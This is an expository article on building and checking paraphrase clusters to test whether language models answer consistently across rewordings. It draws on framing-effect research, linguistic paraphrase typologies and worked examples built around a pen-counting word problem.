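# Building and Validating Paraphrase Clusters for Testing the Robustness of Language Models

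## Paraphrase clusters and what they test

A paraphrase cluster is a set of prompts that differ in wording but ask for the same thing. Researchers use clusters to test how much a language model's answers depend on phrasing. Two people with the same question rarely type the same prompt, so a model that solves a problem in one phrasing but fails it in another is less dependable than a test using only the first phrasing would suggest.

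Most published figures on what models can do come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, often questions with an answer key. Testers mark the model's answers against the key and report its accuracy, the share it got right. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used benchmark of school maths word problems. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark score comes from a single phrasing of each problem. The score therefore does not show how the model would have done if the problems had been worded differently.

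A paraphrase cluster is a set of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. It starts from an existing prompt, the seed, which is often a benchmark question with a known answer. A paraphraser (a person, a set of rules or another language model) then writes more prompts meant to keep the seed's semantic intent, which includes what the seed asks for and every condition that affects the correct answer. The tested model, whose robustness to wording the researchers want to measure, receives each prompt separately, without the others in its context. A flip is a change, from one wording to another, in the model's answer or in whether that answer is correct.

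### A cluster about pens

Here is a small cluster built on a seed in the style of GSM8K, with one bad paraphrase added at the end.

| Prompt | Wording | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | A shop sells pens in packs of 6. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away 5 pens. How many pens does she have left? | 19 |
| Lexical paraphrase | A store sells pens in packets of 6. Maya purchases 4 packets and gives away 5 pens. How many pens does she have left? | 19 |
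| Syntactic paraphrase | Pens are sold by a shop in packs of 6. Maya, who buys 4 packs, gives away 5 pens. How many pens does she have left? | 19 |
| Discourse paraphrase | How many pens does Maya have left? She buys 4 packs at a shop and gives away 5 pens. The shop sells pens in packs of 6. | 19 |
| Faulty paraphrase | A shop sells pens in packs of 6. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away 5 packs. How many pens does she have left? | None that makes sense (24 − 30) |

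Four packs of 6 make 24 pens, and 24 minus 5 is 19. The lexical paraphrase replaces a few words and leaves the rest of each sentence unchanged. The syntactic paraphrase keeps the main content words and changes the grammar around them. The discourse paraphrase puts the question first and the pack size last. Suppose a model answers 19 to the seed and to the lexical and syntactic paraphrases, but answers 24 to the discourse paraphrase, leaving out the subtraction. This change in answer is a flip, and it counts against the model because all four prompts have the same right answer.

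The faulty paraphrase differs from the seed by one word, but Maya cannot give away 5 packs when she has bought only 4. A model might point this out or answer −6, and either is a reasonable response to the prompt as written. The tester marks both wrong because the key's answer is 19, and records a flip even though the model read the prompt correctly. If a model misses the change and answers 19, the tester wrongly counts it as robust.

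Thakur and colleagues report an example from GSM8K in which it is hard to tell whether the model or the paraphrase is at fault. The problem gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total, which is 188 mm. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered correctly on the original, a more polite version, one set in an artist's studio and one that called the second book the "next" book. When another version turned the problem into a string of questions, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. Thakur and colleagues count this as an error caused by wording, but they print that version in shortened form, and the printed part contains none of the measurements. If the full prompt also left them out, Phi-4 was right and the paraphrase was faulty.

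### From a flip to a verdict on the model

The test rests on a short argument:

1. The wordings share one semantic intent.
2. The same intent calls for the same answer.
3. The tested model's answers differ.
4. So the model is responding to the wording.

There is also a background assumption, which is that nothing except the wording changed between one run and the next.

Most of the danger lies in the claim that the wordings share an intent. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, test models on medical prompts, where the stakes are easy to see. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same thing and should lead to the same diagnosis. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" look almost alike and mean the opposite. Unless someone has checked the rewordings, Alkaeed and colleagues argue, a tester cannot separate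 an unstable model from one that responds properly to a changed case. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, make a similar complaint about earlier tests and call the rival explanation "meaning drift". (The vocabulary is not settled: Thakur and colleagues use "drift" for the flips themselves.)

Wordings can be more or less close in meaning, and a test on the pen problem only needs wordings that agree on everything that affects the answer. Thakur and colleagues apply roughly this rule when they screen their paraphrases, reasoning that if the correct answer has changed, so has the problem. They allow "30 minutes" to become "half an hour", but not "8 days" to become "72 hours".

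The assumption that the same intent calls for the same answer is safe enough for arithmetic, but much less safe for a poem or a piece of advice, where two different replies may both be good. Faghih and colleagues keep to factual and mathematical questions partly for this reason. Even with arithmetic, "the same answer" has to mean the same content. Thakur and colleagues accept "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as one answer, whereas a marker who compared replies letter by letter would count a change from one to another as a flip.

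Replies to the same prompt can also differ by chance. A language model builds its reply one piece at a time, computing a probability for each possible next piece. Many systems then choose among these pieces partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the system always picks the most probable piece, and higher values make it more likely to pick improbable ones.

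Thakur and colleagues set the temperature to zero and attribute any remaining differences to wording, which is probably a little too confident. Replies vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that is backed by nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends running each item several times. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt once. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the model's randomness from the effect of the changed prompt, and treat their estimate of that effect as an upper bound. Testers can measure the randomness directly by resubmitting exactly the same wording and counting how often the answer changes. This rate is the noise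 floor. If the model answers 24 once in ten runs of the pen seed, a single 24 on the discourse paraphrase is weak evidence that the wording changed the answer.

When the argument holds, it shows only that wording made a difference, not why. Flips measure consistency, not correctness, so a model that wrongly answers 24 to every wording in the pen cluster has no flips. This also means a tester can look for flips without an answer key. If a model answers 19 to one wording and 24 to another, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the correct answer is. The key shows which answers are wrong, and so whether the rewording hurt, helped, or only replaced one wrong answer with another, such as 24 with 29.

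### Why several wordings and not two

Two wordings are enough to detect a flip in the model's answer but often too few to interpret it. If the model answers 24 to the seed and 19 to the lexical paraphrase, a tester with only those two wordings cannot tell whether the seed is unusually hard for the model or the paraphrase unusually easy. If the model also answers 19 to the syntactic and discourse paraphrases, the seed looks more like the unusual one. Using different kinds of rewording also gives some idea of which kind of change causes flips. A pair also covers very few of the wordings users might type, so a model that passes one rewording may well fail another.

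Published clusters vary a lot in size. Alkaeed and colleagues generated ten candidate rewordings for each of 200 medical prompts. Thakur and colleagues kept about 20 per problem on average, with as few as 3 and as many as 92. More wordings make at least one flip more likely, which complicates any score based on clusters of unequal size.

A larger cluster also gives some protection against bad paraphrases. If several otherwise accurate models all fail on the same rewording, someone should reread it. Shared failures are ambiguous, though. Thakur and colleagues found that the kinds of rewording that reduced accuracy most were largely the same across their eight models, and they conclude that fragility is a property of the rewording, not the model. The same pattern would appear if those kinds of rewording tended to alter the problem.

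Comparing answers within each cluster reveals changes that cancel out in an average. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on four benchmarks. Rewording typically changed a model's accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. They also compared each model's most common grade across a cluster with its grade on the seed, and for some models the two differed on about 23% of questions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% whether measured by the seed grades or the most common grades, but the two grades differed on 23.1% of questions. Some of these differences matter less than others, because a change from a wrong answer to "not attempted" also counts.

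### Paraphrases, typos and formatting

Testers can also disturb a prompt by misspelling a word ("Maya buys 4 pcaks"), putting quotation marks or blank lines around the question, or splitting a word in two. These changes don't reword the sentence, and they mainly test whether the model can handle damaged or oddly presented input. A paraphrase, by contrast, is a clean prompt that another careful user could have written. It is also riskier to make, because rewording the pen problem can change its answer, as "gives away 5 packs" shows, while adding a blank line is very unlikely to.

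Typos and paraphrases also affect models differently. Romanou and colleagues measured their effects separately on six multiple-choice benchmarks, taking the most harmful change of each type and averaging across the benchmarks. Word-level damage such as typos lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.49 percentage points, while paraphrasing lowered it by 0.38. For OpenAI's GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.32 and 5.66 points. A single score that pooled typos and paraphrases would misrepresent Claude's sensitivity to both.

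The 0.38 is a change in average accuracy, in which flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out, so it doesn't prove that wording hardly matters to that model. The choice of paraphraser may also have affected the result. The language model GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and Romanou and colleagues raise the possibility that such paraphrases standardise a question and make it easier to answer.

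### From software testing to language models

The underlying idea is older than language models. For many programs, nobody can readily check whether an output is right, so Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking known relations between inputs and outputs instead. It is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest route from x to y in a large network, but if every link runs both ways, the shortest route from y to x must be equally long, so two different lengths reveal a bug. Guichard, Ruane and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases*, applied a related method to an airline chatbot by swapping synonyms into customers' requests. The bot often mistook a cancellation for a booking when the request used a word like "delete", though they admit that "delete" may not be a fair synonym for "cancel". In a separate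 check of 60 rewordings that the software had passed, all four human judges rejected 27. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. Its invariance test, borrowed from metamorphic testing, changes the input in a way that should not affect the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. The changes included typos, new place names and synonyms, and the test needs no answer key. Hudson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Ask me in your own words*, had crowd workers reword the fixed questions that told a model which task to perform. One model, MQAN, fell from 86.4% to 23.4% on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. In the tests of 2026, language models do much of the work that people did for Hudson and Al Moubayed. Thakur and colleagues use one model to write the rewordings, a second to check them and a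 third to mark the answers. Replacing these models barely changed which tested models appeared most fragile, but Thakur and colleagues have not measured whether the checks agree with human judgement.

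## What it means for two wordings to say the same thing

A paraphrase cluster can reveal a fault in a model only if its wordings share one intent. Saying that they "mean the same" is a vague way to support that claim, because the phrase can refer to at least five standards, and two prompts can meet some of them but not others.

### Five standards

- Two statements have the same truth conditions if no possible situation makes one true and the other false. Each then follows from the other, which is why logicians also speak of two-way entailment. Questions are neither true nor false, but two questions match on this standard if the same answer would be right in every possible situation.
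- Two wordings have approximately the same meaning if they differ only in shading or detail. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, call such wordings quasi-paraphrases.
- Two wordings have the same speaker's intent if their writers wanted to get the same thing across, or to get the same thing back.
- Two prompts have the same correct answer if the answer key has the same entry for both.
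- Two prompts set the same task if they call for the same kind of work, such as multiplying and then subtracting, whatever the particular numbers are.

Any two of these standards disagree on at least one row of the table below.

| Prompts compared | Truth conditions | Approximate meaning | Speaker's intent | Correct answer | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "What is 24 − 5?" / "What is the eighth prime number?" | Same | Different | Different | Same (19) | Different |
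| The pen problem with 4 packs / with 40 packs | Different | Different | Different | Different (19, 235) | Same |
| Maya gives away 5 pens / 5 packs, where the second writer meant to type "pens" | Different | Different | Same | Different | Same |
| "Disneyland is 32 miles from here" / "Disneyland is around 30 minutes from here", then "Could I walk there in ten minutes?" | Different | Same | Same | Same (no) | Same |
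| "Their buses seat 40 students each" / "Their buses cram in 40 students each", then "Is the writer criticising the buses?" | Same, for the statement about the buses | Same | Different | Different (no, yes) | Same |

The sentences about Disneyland and the buses come from Bhagat and Hovy, who accept both pairs as quasi-paraphrases. "Seat" and "cram in" give the same capacity, but "cram in" also suggests that the buses are too full. This difference doesn't matter if the prompt asks how many students three buses can carry, which is 120 with either wording, but it changes the answer if the prompt asks about the writer's attitude.

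In the row about prime numbers, the statements that 24 minus 5 is 19 and that the eighth prime number is 19 count as logically equivalent because both are true in every possible situation. The same holds for any two truths of arithmetic. Two-way entailment is usually the strictest standard for everyday statements, but in pure mathematics it doesn't separate paraphrases from unrelated truths. This affects the pen problem less, because the facts of its story could have been different.

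Most bad paraphrases resemble the row about pens and packs. A paraphraser nearly always means to ask the same thing as the seed, so that intention is poor evidence that the new prompt is equivalent to it. Semantic intent therefore has to be a property of the prompt as written.

The correct answer is easier to check, and Brittlebench uses it to define equivalence. But suppose a paraphraser turns the pen seed into "Maya has 24 pens and gives away 5." The answer is still 19, although the paraphraser has already done the multiplication. If a model fails the seed and solves this version, the reason may only be that two steps are harder than one. For arithmetic, a sensible rule is that two wordings are equivalent if, as written, they pose the same question, have the same correct answer, and require the same work from the model.

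### Exact and approximate paraphrase

Linguists disagree on how close in meaning two wordings must be to count as paraphrases. Bhagat and Hovy begin with the strict logical view, which requires exactly the same meaning. Most of the linguists they cite require less. De Beaugrande and Dressler (1981) require only "approximate conceptual equivalence among outwardly different material". For Hirst (2003), paraphrases describe the same situation in different ways and may differ in evaluation, connotation and viewpoint. Mel'čuk (2012) holds that two sentences need only be roughly synonymous to come from the same underlying representation of meaning, and also accepts everyday implications.

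Bhagat and Hovy define paraphrase broadly. Their quasi-paraphrases are "sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning using different words", and they deliberately ignore differences in evaluation, in connotation and in words such as "might" and "must". They pair "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube", and their two annotators accepted, on average, 70% of the test pairs made by this kind of change. Such pairs are a problem for anyone building a cluster, because these two sentences call for opposite answers to the question "Has Google completed the purchase?" But Bhagat and Hovy were not designing tests of language models, and they say that which paraphrases are useful probably depends on the application.

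Later work has not settled the matter. In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and sorted 25 kinds of paraphrasing into those that must keep the meaning exactly and those that may change it slightly. The looser group includes adapting a text for readers elsewhere. In their example, a pound of rice at about one dollar becomes half a kilo at about one euro and 50 cents. Even the strict group includes a simplification in which a man who settled in London, "devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching", becomes a man who lived in London and was a teacher. Dropping "chiefly" removes the suggestion that he did other things too. A tester who uses an existing collection of paraphrases also adopts its makers' standard for sameness of meaning, which, Gohsen and colleagues complain, the makers have usually not spelled out.

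The standard affects what judges decide. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, asked a small model, Llama 3 8B, whether pairs of sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". On 167 pairs of true paraphrases, mostly short sentences from a set of linguistic guidelines, the model wrongly said no to 9.0% when the question used the first term, 34.7% with the second and 35.3% with the third. (This is a small case of sensitivity to wording in its own right, although the three questions don't quite ask the same thing.)

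People also find it hard to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. For the same benchmark, a semantics expert and a student judged 338 sentence pairs that earlier raters had scored between 4 and 5 on a 0-to-5 similarity scale. They disagreed at first on 56 pairs, and discussion left 13 of those unresolved. Michail and colleagues labelled the 13 as non-paraphrases, reasoning that it is easier to argue that two sentences differ than to prove that they don't. The final labels counted only 109 of the 338 pairs as paraphrases, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that two sentences mean the same thing.

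The most extreme position that Bhagat and Hovy report is the linguist Eve Clark's Principle of Contrast: "Every two forms (in language) contrast in meaning." *On the pragmatics of contrast* (Clark, 1990) bases the principle on the inferences that speakers and listeners make from a choice of words. "Purchase" is more formal than "buy", and choosing "store" over "shop" may suggest where the writer lives.

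If Clark is right, no cluster contains two prompts with exactly the same meaning, so testers need a less strict standard, which is equivalence relative to a purpose. The tester first decides what would make a response correct, then checks whether the difference in meaning between the prompts would change that. The number of pens Maya has left does not depend on how formal the prompt is, so "buys" and "purchases" are equivalent for that question. They are not equivalent if the prompt also tells the model to match the user's style. Leth's *The Possibility of Paraphrase* defends a similarly undemanding notion against the view that, in some areas of language, any rewording distorts the original.

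### How small differences add up

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Two-way entailment and having the same correct answer are both transitive, but approximate sameness is not. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie (2008) draw a related contrast between logical implication, which is transitive, and intuitive or probabilistic implication, which may not be.

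Bhagat and Hovy's own examples show the problem. They pair "is in talks to buy" with "bought", and "bought" with "must buy", so two approved steps lead from a negotiation to an obligation. A longer chain can start from the pen seed:

1. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away 5 pens.
2. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away about 5 pens.
3. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away a few pens.
4. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away some of her pens.
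5. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away her pens.

Each line is close to the one above it. The correct answer to the first is 19, but by the third line nobody can give an exact number, and the last line most naturally means that Maya has no pens left.

Suppose a tester could measure differences in meaning as distances, and each paraphrase in a chain lay at most ε from the one before it. After n steps, the wording could be as far as nε from the seed. Even without a chain, two paraphrases that each lie within ε of the seed can be as far as 2ε apart. If the seed says "Chris is slim", then "slender" and "skinny" are both fairly close to it, but "slender" leans towards a compliment and "skinny" towards a criticism.

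A checker should therefore compare every paraphrase with the seed, and not just with the version it was made from, especially when a paraphraser keeps rewriting its own latest output. The checker should also compare the paraphrases with one another if possible, because a change in the model's answer between two of them counts against the model only if those two are equivalent. A cluster with 20 paraphrases needs 20 comparisons with the seed, but 210 if the checker compares every pair of wordings. A tester who can't make that many comparisons can count only the answers that differ from the answer to the seed.

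### Does the same intent call for the same answer?

Showing that two wordings mean the same thing does not settle whether they should get the same response. Decision theorists have debated a version of this question for decades in work on human choices. The principle of description invariance holds that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, treat this principle as essential to any theory of rational choice. They also propose counting two descriptions as equivalent if the person deciding would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem.

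People often violate the principle. In one study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 radiation patients live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Another group read the same statistics as deaths, with 10 and 66 for surgery and 0 and 78 for radiation. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second, and the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

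Tversky and Kahneman regard framing effects, in which equivalent descriptions lead to different choices, as failures of rationality. A paraphrase test applies much the same principle to language models.

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logical equivalence is the wrong standard. A patient who hears "90 of 100 live" learns the survival rate and also that the doctor chose to talk about survival. If that choice depends on what the doctor knows or believes, the patient can infer something from it. Two descriptions are information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. On this view, responding differently to two descriptions is irrational only when they are information equivalent.

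The argument needs only Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let A and B be the two wordings a speaker could use, and let C be a relevant fact, such as that this treatment works better than its rivals. If speakers are more likely to use A when C is true than when it is false, then hearing A makes C more probable than hearing B does:

P(A | C) > P(A | not C) implies P(C | A) > P(C | B).

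Suppose, for example, that a patient initially gives C a probability of 50%, and that doctors talk about survival rather than deaths 80% of the time when C is true and 40% of the time when it is false. The patient should raise the probability of C to 0.40/0.60, or 67%, after hearing about survival, and lower it to 0.10/0.40, or 25%, after hearing about deaths.

Experiments suggest speakers choose their words in this way. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die six times and describe the result. Some people's die had one black side and five white ones, and other people's had the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of the people with the mostly white die described the outcome in terms of black, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. People tended to mention a colour that had come up more often than they would expect.

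Listeners seem to pick up on such choices. In another experiment, the experimenter gave participants a full glass and an empty one and asked them to pour water between them and set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants were more likely to set down the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup. In six experiments with 1,211 people, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025, *From preference shifts to information leaks*) found that framing effects consistently shrank when speaker and listener were competing, which makes sense if listeners treat the wording as a hint and trust a rival's hints less. Restricting the speaker's choice of wording should also have weakened the hint, but it only sometimes reduced the effect.

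Two sentences can entail each other and still suggest different things because of their grammar. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" and "Boys are just as good as girls at math" entail each other, but the first makes boys the standard of comparison. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 US adults a report containing one version or the other and asked which group was naturally more skilled. Among the 29% who did not name these sentences as an influence on their judgement, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among everyone else, the figures were 51% and 29%. A paraphraser could easily mistake this swap for a harmless syntactic change.

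The case for information leakage is strongest for single proportions, such as survival rates. It is weaker for choices between a safe option and a gamble, such as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, say that nobody has established leakage in such choices. They offer another defence. A person may have no settled preference between the two options, so someone who picks the safe option under one wording and the gamble under the other has been inconsistent, but neither choice was wrong.

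McKenzie and colleagues also question whether people want to be consistent. They asked participants to rate how lean or fatty some ground beef was, describing it once as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The participants then saw the two descriptions side by side and could revise their ratings, but only 15% of the whole group did. So Tversky and Kahneman's test of reflection may not produce the result they expected.

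### When a different response is reasonable

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and many of their prompts come from people, so some sensitivity to a speaker's choice of words could be a sign of competent reading. But a hint in the wording justifies a different response only if the prompt leaves a relevant question open and speakers use that wording more often when the question has a particular answer. The response also has to change in the direction the hint supports, and by a reasonable amount.

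Suppose one user writes "85% of patients on this treatment survive five years. Should I have it?" and another writes that 15% die within five years and asks the same question. A slightly more cautious reply to the second user is defensible, because the wording may be a sign that the treatment does worse than the alternatives. Recommending the treatment to one user and advising the other against it is much harder to defend. If both prompts also state that the standard treatment has a 70% survival rate, the wording adds little information about how the treatments compare, so there is much less reason for the replies to differ. A tester can also give both halves of the statistic in every wording ("85% survive and 15% die"). McKenzie and colleagues report that Kühberger (1995) eliminated the framing effect in a choice like the one about 600 lives by describing the safe option in full.

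These precautions are useful because information equivalence is hard to judge by reading. In their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie point out that a reader can usually see whether two frames are logically equivalent, but finding out what they reveal takes research into how people talk. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses pairs of this kind to explore whether such hints belong to a sentence's meaning or only to its use. A tester can leave that philosophical question open, since the hint matters whenever it bears on the response.

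Hints in the wording can't justify a changed answer on the pen problem, because the stated facts determine the answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) used number comparisons for the same reason. The correct answer was always "more", "less" or "equal", and the study found that framing pushed models towards errors in a consistent direction.

A misleading question is a slightly different case. *FramingQA* (2026) keeps the evidence fixed and changes whether the question names the correct answer or a wrong one, and models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact. The equivalent for the pen seed would be "Why does Maya have 24 pens left?", which is not a paraphrase because it adds a false claim. A good reply would reject that claim, unlike a reply to the seed, but should still arrive at 19.

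Choices without an answer key are harder to judge. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) collected 1,640 responses to each of two versions of a choice, and treats the versions as logically equivalent. Models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% to the other. Logical equivalence alone does not prove that this difference of 64.5 percentage points is a fault, though it may be.

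A more direct approach is to give the models extra information and see whether the wording still matters. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble after opening either none of seven information cards or up to two, three or four of them. If the models were using the wording to infer missing information, the cards should have reduced its effect. The gap between the gain and loss wordings did shrink in most models, but it fell within the study's 10-point threshold in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. This makes information leakage a less likely explanation for the whole effect but doesn't rule it out, because the cards may not have covered whatever the wording implied. The study tested only models that answer directly. It cites work by Ge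 and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, were largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

Many questions of value, and some decisions about whether to refuse a request, have no clearly best answer. A tester can still report how often a model's choice changes with the wording in these cases, but to call each change an error, the tester would also have to argue that one of the choices was wrong.

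## Lexical, syntactic and discourse changes

A paraphraser can reword the pen problem by swapping words, restructuring sentences or rearranging the whole prompt. Each kind of change tends to introduce its own errors, so knowing which kind was used helps a checker find them. But it isn't enough to establish that the paraphrase kept the original meaning, because the same word swap can be harmless in one sentence and change the meaning of another.

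### The Extended Paraphrase Typology

Linguists have compiled several lists of the ways two wordings can differ. The Extended Paraphrase Typology, from Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó's *ETPC* (2018), is especially useful for checking paraphrases because it covers changes that alter the meaning as well as changes that preserve it. It has 27 types in seven groups. Most types describe one small change, such as replacing a single word, and a pair of sentences often differs by several such changes.

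Kovatchev and colleagues mark 14 of the 27 types as always preserving the sense, 11 as sometimes preserving it and 2 as never preserving it.

| Group | Always | Sometimes | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morphology | Modal verbs ("might" / "could"); derived forms ("failed" / "failure") | Inflection ("boat" / "boats") | |
| Lexicon | Spelling; habitual synonyms; format ("12" / "twelve") | Contextual synonyms; named entities | |
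| Lexico-syntax | Compact or spelled-out phrases ("Tina's birthday" / "the birthday of Tina") | Habitual opposites; contextual opposites; converses ("buy" / "sell") | |
| Syntax | Ellipsis; coordination; subordination and nesting | Voice and similar alternations; negation switching | |
| Discourse | Punctuation; sentence type (such as question or statement); other changes of sentence structure | Direct and indirect speech | |
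| Other | Order | Additions and deletions; general inferences | |
| Extremes | Identical text | | Entailment; non-paraphrase |

"Entailment" here covers pairs that are logically related but differ substantially in information. The annotation guidelines in Kovatchev's *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level* (2022) give the example "Google was in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube". Bhagat and Hovy accept the same pair as a quasi-paraphrase, so a tester has to choose a standard before combining the two lists.

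Testers should read "always" with care, because the guidelines' wording is "(almost) always" and Kovatchev and colleagues only require two texts to have approximately the same meaning. A test with an answer key needs a closer match. The guidelines' one example for modal verbs changes "who they might be" to "who they could be", which is harmless, but the same type covers a change from "may" to "must", which turns a permission into an obligation. At least six of the 14 "always" types can change the answer to a prompt, as the examples below show.

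Kovatchev and colleagues applied the typology to 5,801 pairs of news sentences, including 1,901 that earlier annotators had judged not to be paraphrases. The non-paraphrases typically shared most of their words and structure. Of the changes that altered the meaning, 52% were additions or deletions, 27.5% were swapped names or dates, and 9.3% were contextual synonyms. Changes in syntax or discourse almost never altered the meaning.

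A passive or a reordering may still change the meaning. Changes of syntax and discourse were uncommon in this corpus, making up under 10% of the harmless changes too. The two sentences in each pair also come from different news reports, and reporters often include different facts, which would explain many of the additions and deletions. A paraphraser trying to keep the meaning may make other mistakes. Still, extra phrases, missing phrases, names and dates are sensible things to check first.

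### Lexical changes

The simplest lexical change replaces a word with a synonym. Kovatchev and colleagues distinguish habitual synonyms, such as "magistrate" and "judge", which have nearly the same dictionary meaning, from contextual synonyms, which match only in a particular text. For example, "cargo" and "explosives" are contextual synonyms in a pair of reports about a ship whose owners advertised its cargo of explosives for sale.

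Even a habitual synonym has to fit the sense in which a word is used. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) points out that "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money, but not in one about a boat tied up on the bank.

Replacing a word with a near-synonym can change the correct answer to a prompt. In one of the news pairs, a man "beat" testicular cancer in one version and "battled" it in the other. Both verbs describe a struggle with the disease, but only "beat" means that he overcame it. If the prompt then asks whether the man recovered, the correct answer for the "beat" version is yes, while the "battled" version doesn't give enough information to answer.

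Replacing one name with another requires knowledge of the world. "Mr. Hussein" and "Saddam" refer to the same person in two reports about Saddam Hussein's daughters, but the words alone don't guarantee that. Changing only the format of a date can also change its meaning. The guidelines pair "03/08/1984" with "Aug 3 1984" and treat format changes as always safe, but an American reader would normally take the first date to be March 8.

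Replacing a specific word with a more general one usually loses information. Strictly, "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick" but not the reverse, since the dog could be a poodle, although Wahle describes the two as entailing each other. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "The patient has not taken ibuprofen" doesn't imply "The patient has not taken any painkillers", so a paraphraser who generalises here adds a claim that isn't in the seed. A model might then be right to give different advice about the next dose.

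Quantifiers, the words for how much or how many, cause similar problems. Kovatchev's guidelines accept "Only 20% of the students were late" and "Most of the students were on time" as paraphrases. But if the prompt adds that the class has 50 students and asks how many were on time, the answer is 40 with the first sentence and can't be determined exactly with the second. Modal verbs matter most in instructions. A response without a diagram can satisfy "Your answer may include a diagram" but not "Your answer must include a diagram."

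Technical terms are a less obvious problem because their parts look like ordinary words. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model replace words with synonyms throughout three benchmarks and told it to keep specialist terminology. The model failed to do so in the paper's own example, a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The model changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of psychological theories and concepts, and a name no longer refers to the same thing when its parts are replaced.

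Across 23 models, lexical changes lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.72 percentage points, while syntactic changes lowered it by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract grammar, but terms that the rewriting model damaged could account for part of the difference. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, they told the rewriting model to leave that phrase unchanged. The two effects were much closer there, with losses of 3.38 points for lexical changes and 2.72 for syntactic ones on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. This comparison is only suggestive because the benchmarks differ in many other ways. Finding out how many terms the rewriting model damaged would require rereading a sample of the MMLU questions.

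### Syntactic changes

The table below gives a sound and a faulty example of each of the typology's five syntactic types, using the characters from the pen problem.

| Operation | Sound rewording | Faulty rewording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice | "Maya gives away 5 pens" / "5 pens are given away by Maya" | "Maya gives Leo 5 pens" / "Maya is given 5 pens by Leo" |
| Coordination | "Maya buys 4 packs and she buys a ruler" / "Maya buys 4 packs and a ruler" | "Maya buys 4 packs and Leo buys 4 packs" / "Maya and Leo buy 4 packs" |
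| Subordination | "Maya buys 4 packs. She gives away 5 pens" / "Maya, who buys 4 packs, gives away 5 pens" | "Maya gives away the pens, which are blue" / "Maya gives away the pens which are blue" |
| Ellipsis | "Maya can count and Leo can count" / "Maya can count and Leo can too" | "Maya sells her pens and Leo sells his pens" / "Maya sells her pens and Leo does too" |
| Negation switching | "Maya does not have any pens" / "Maya has no pens" | "Maya did not say that the pens were blue" / "Maya said that the pens were not blue" |

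The faulty change of voice swaps the giver and the receiver, and the faulty coordination can halve a total. If a pack holds 6 pens and Maya and Leo each buy 4 packs, they have 48 pens. But "Maya and Leo buy 4 packs" can also mean that they buy 4 packs between them, which gives them 24 pens.

Removing a comma can have a similar effect. With the comma, Maya gives away all the pens, which happen to be blue, but without it she may be giving away only the blue ones. With the ellipsis, Leo could be selling Maya's pens instead of his own. The switched negation adds a claim about the colour that the original doesn't make. Kovatchev and colleagues mark coordination, subordination, ellipsis and punctuation as always preserving sense, so a checker who skipped those types would miss three of these five faults.

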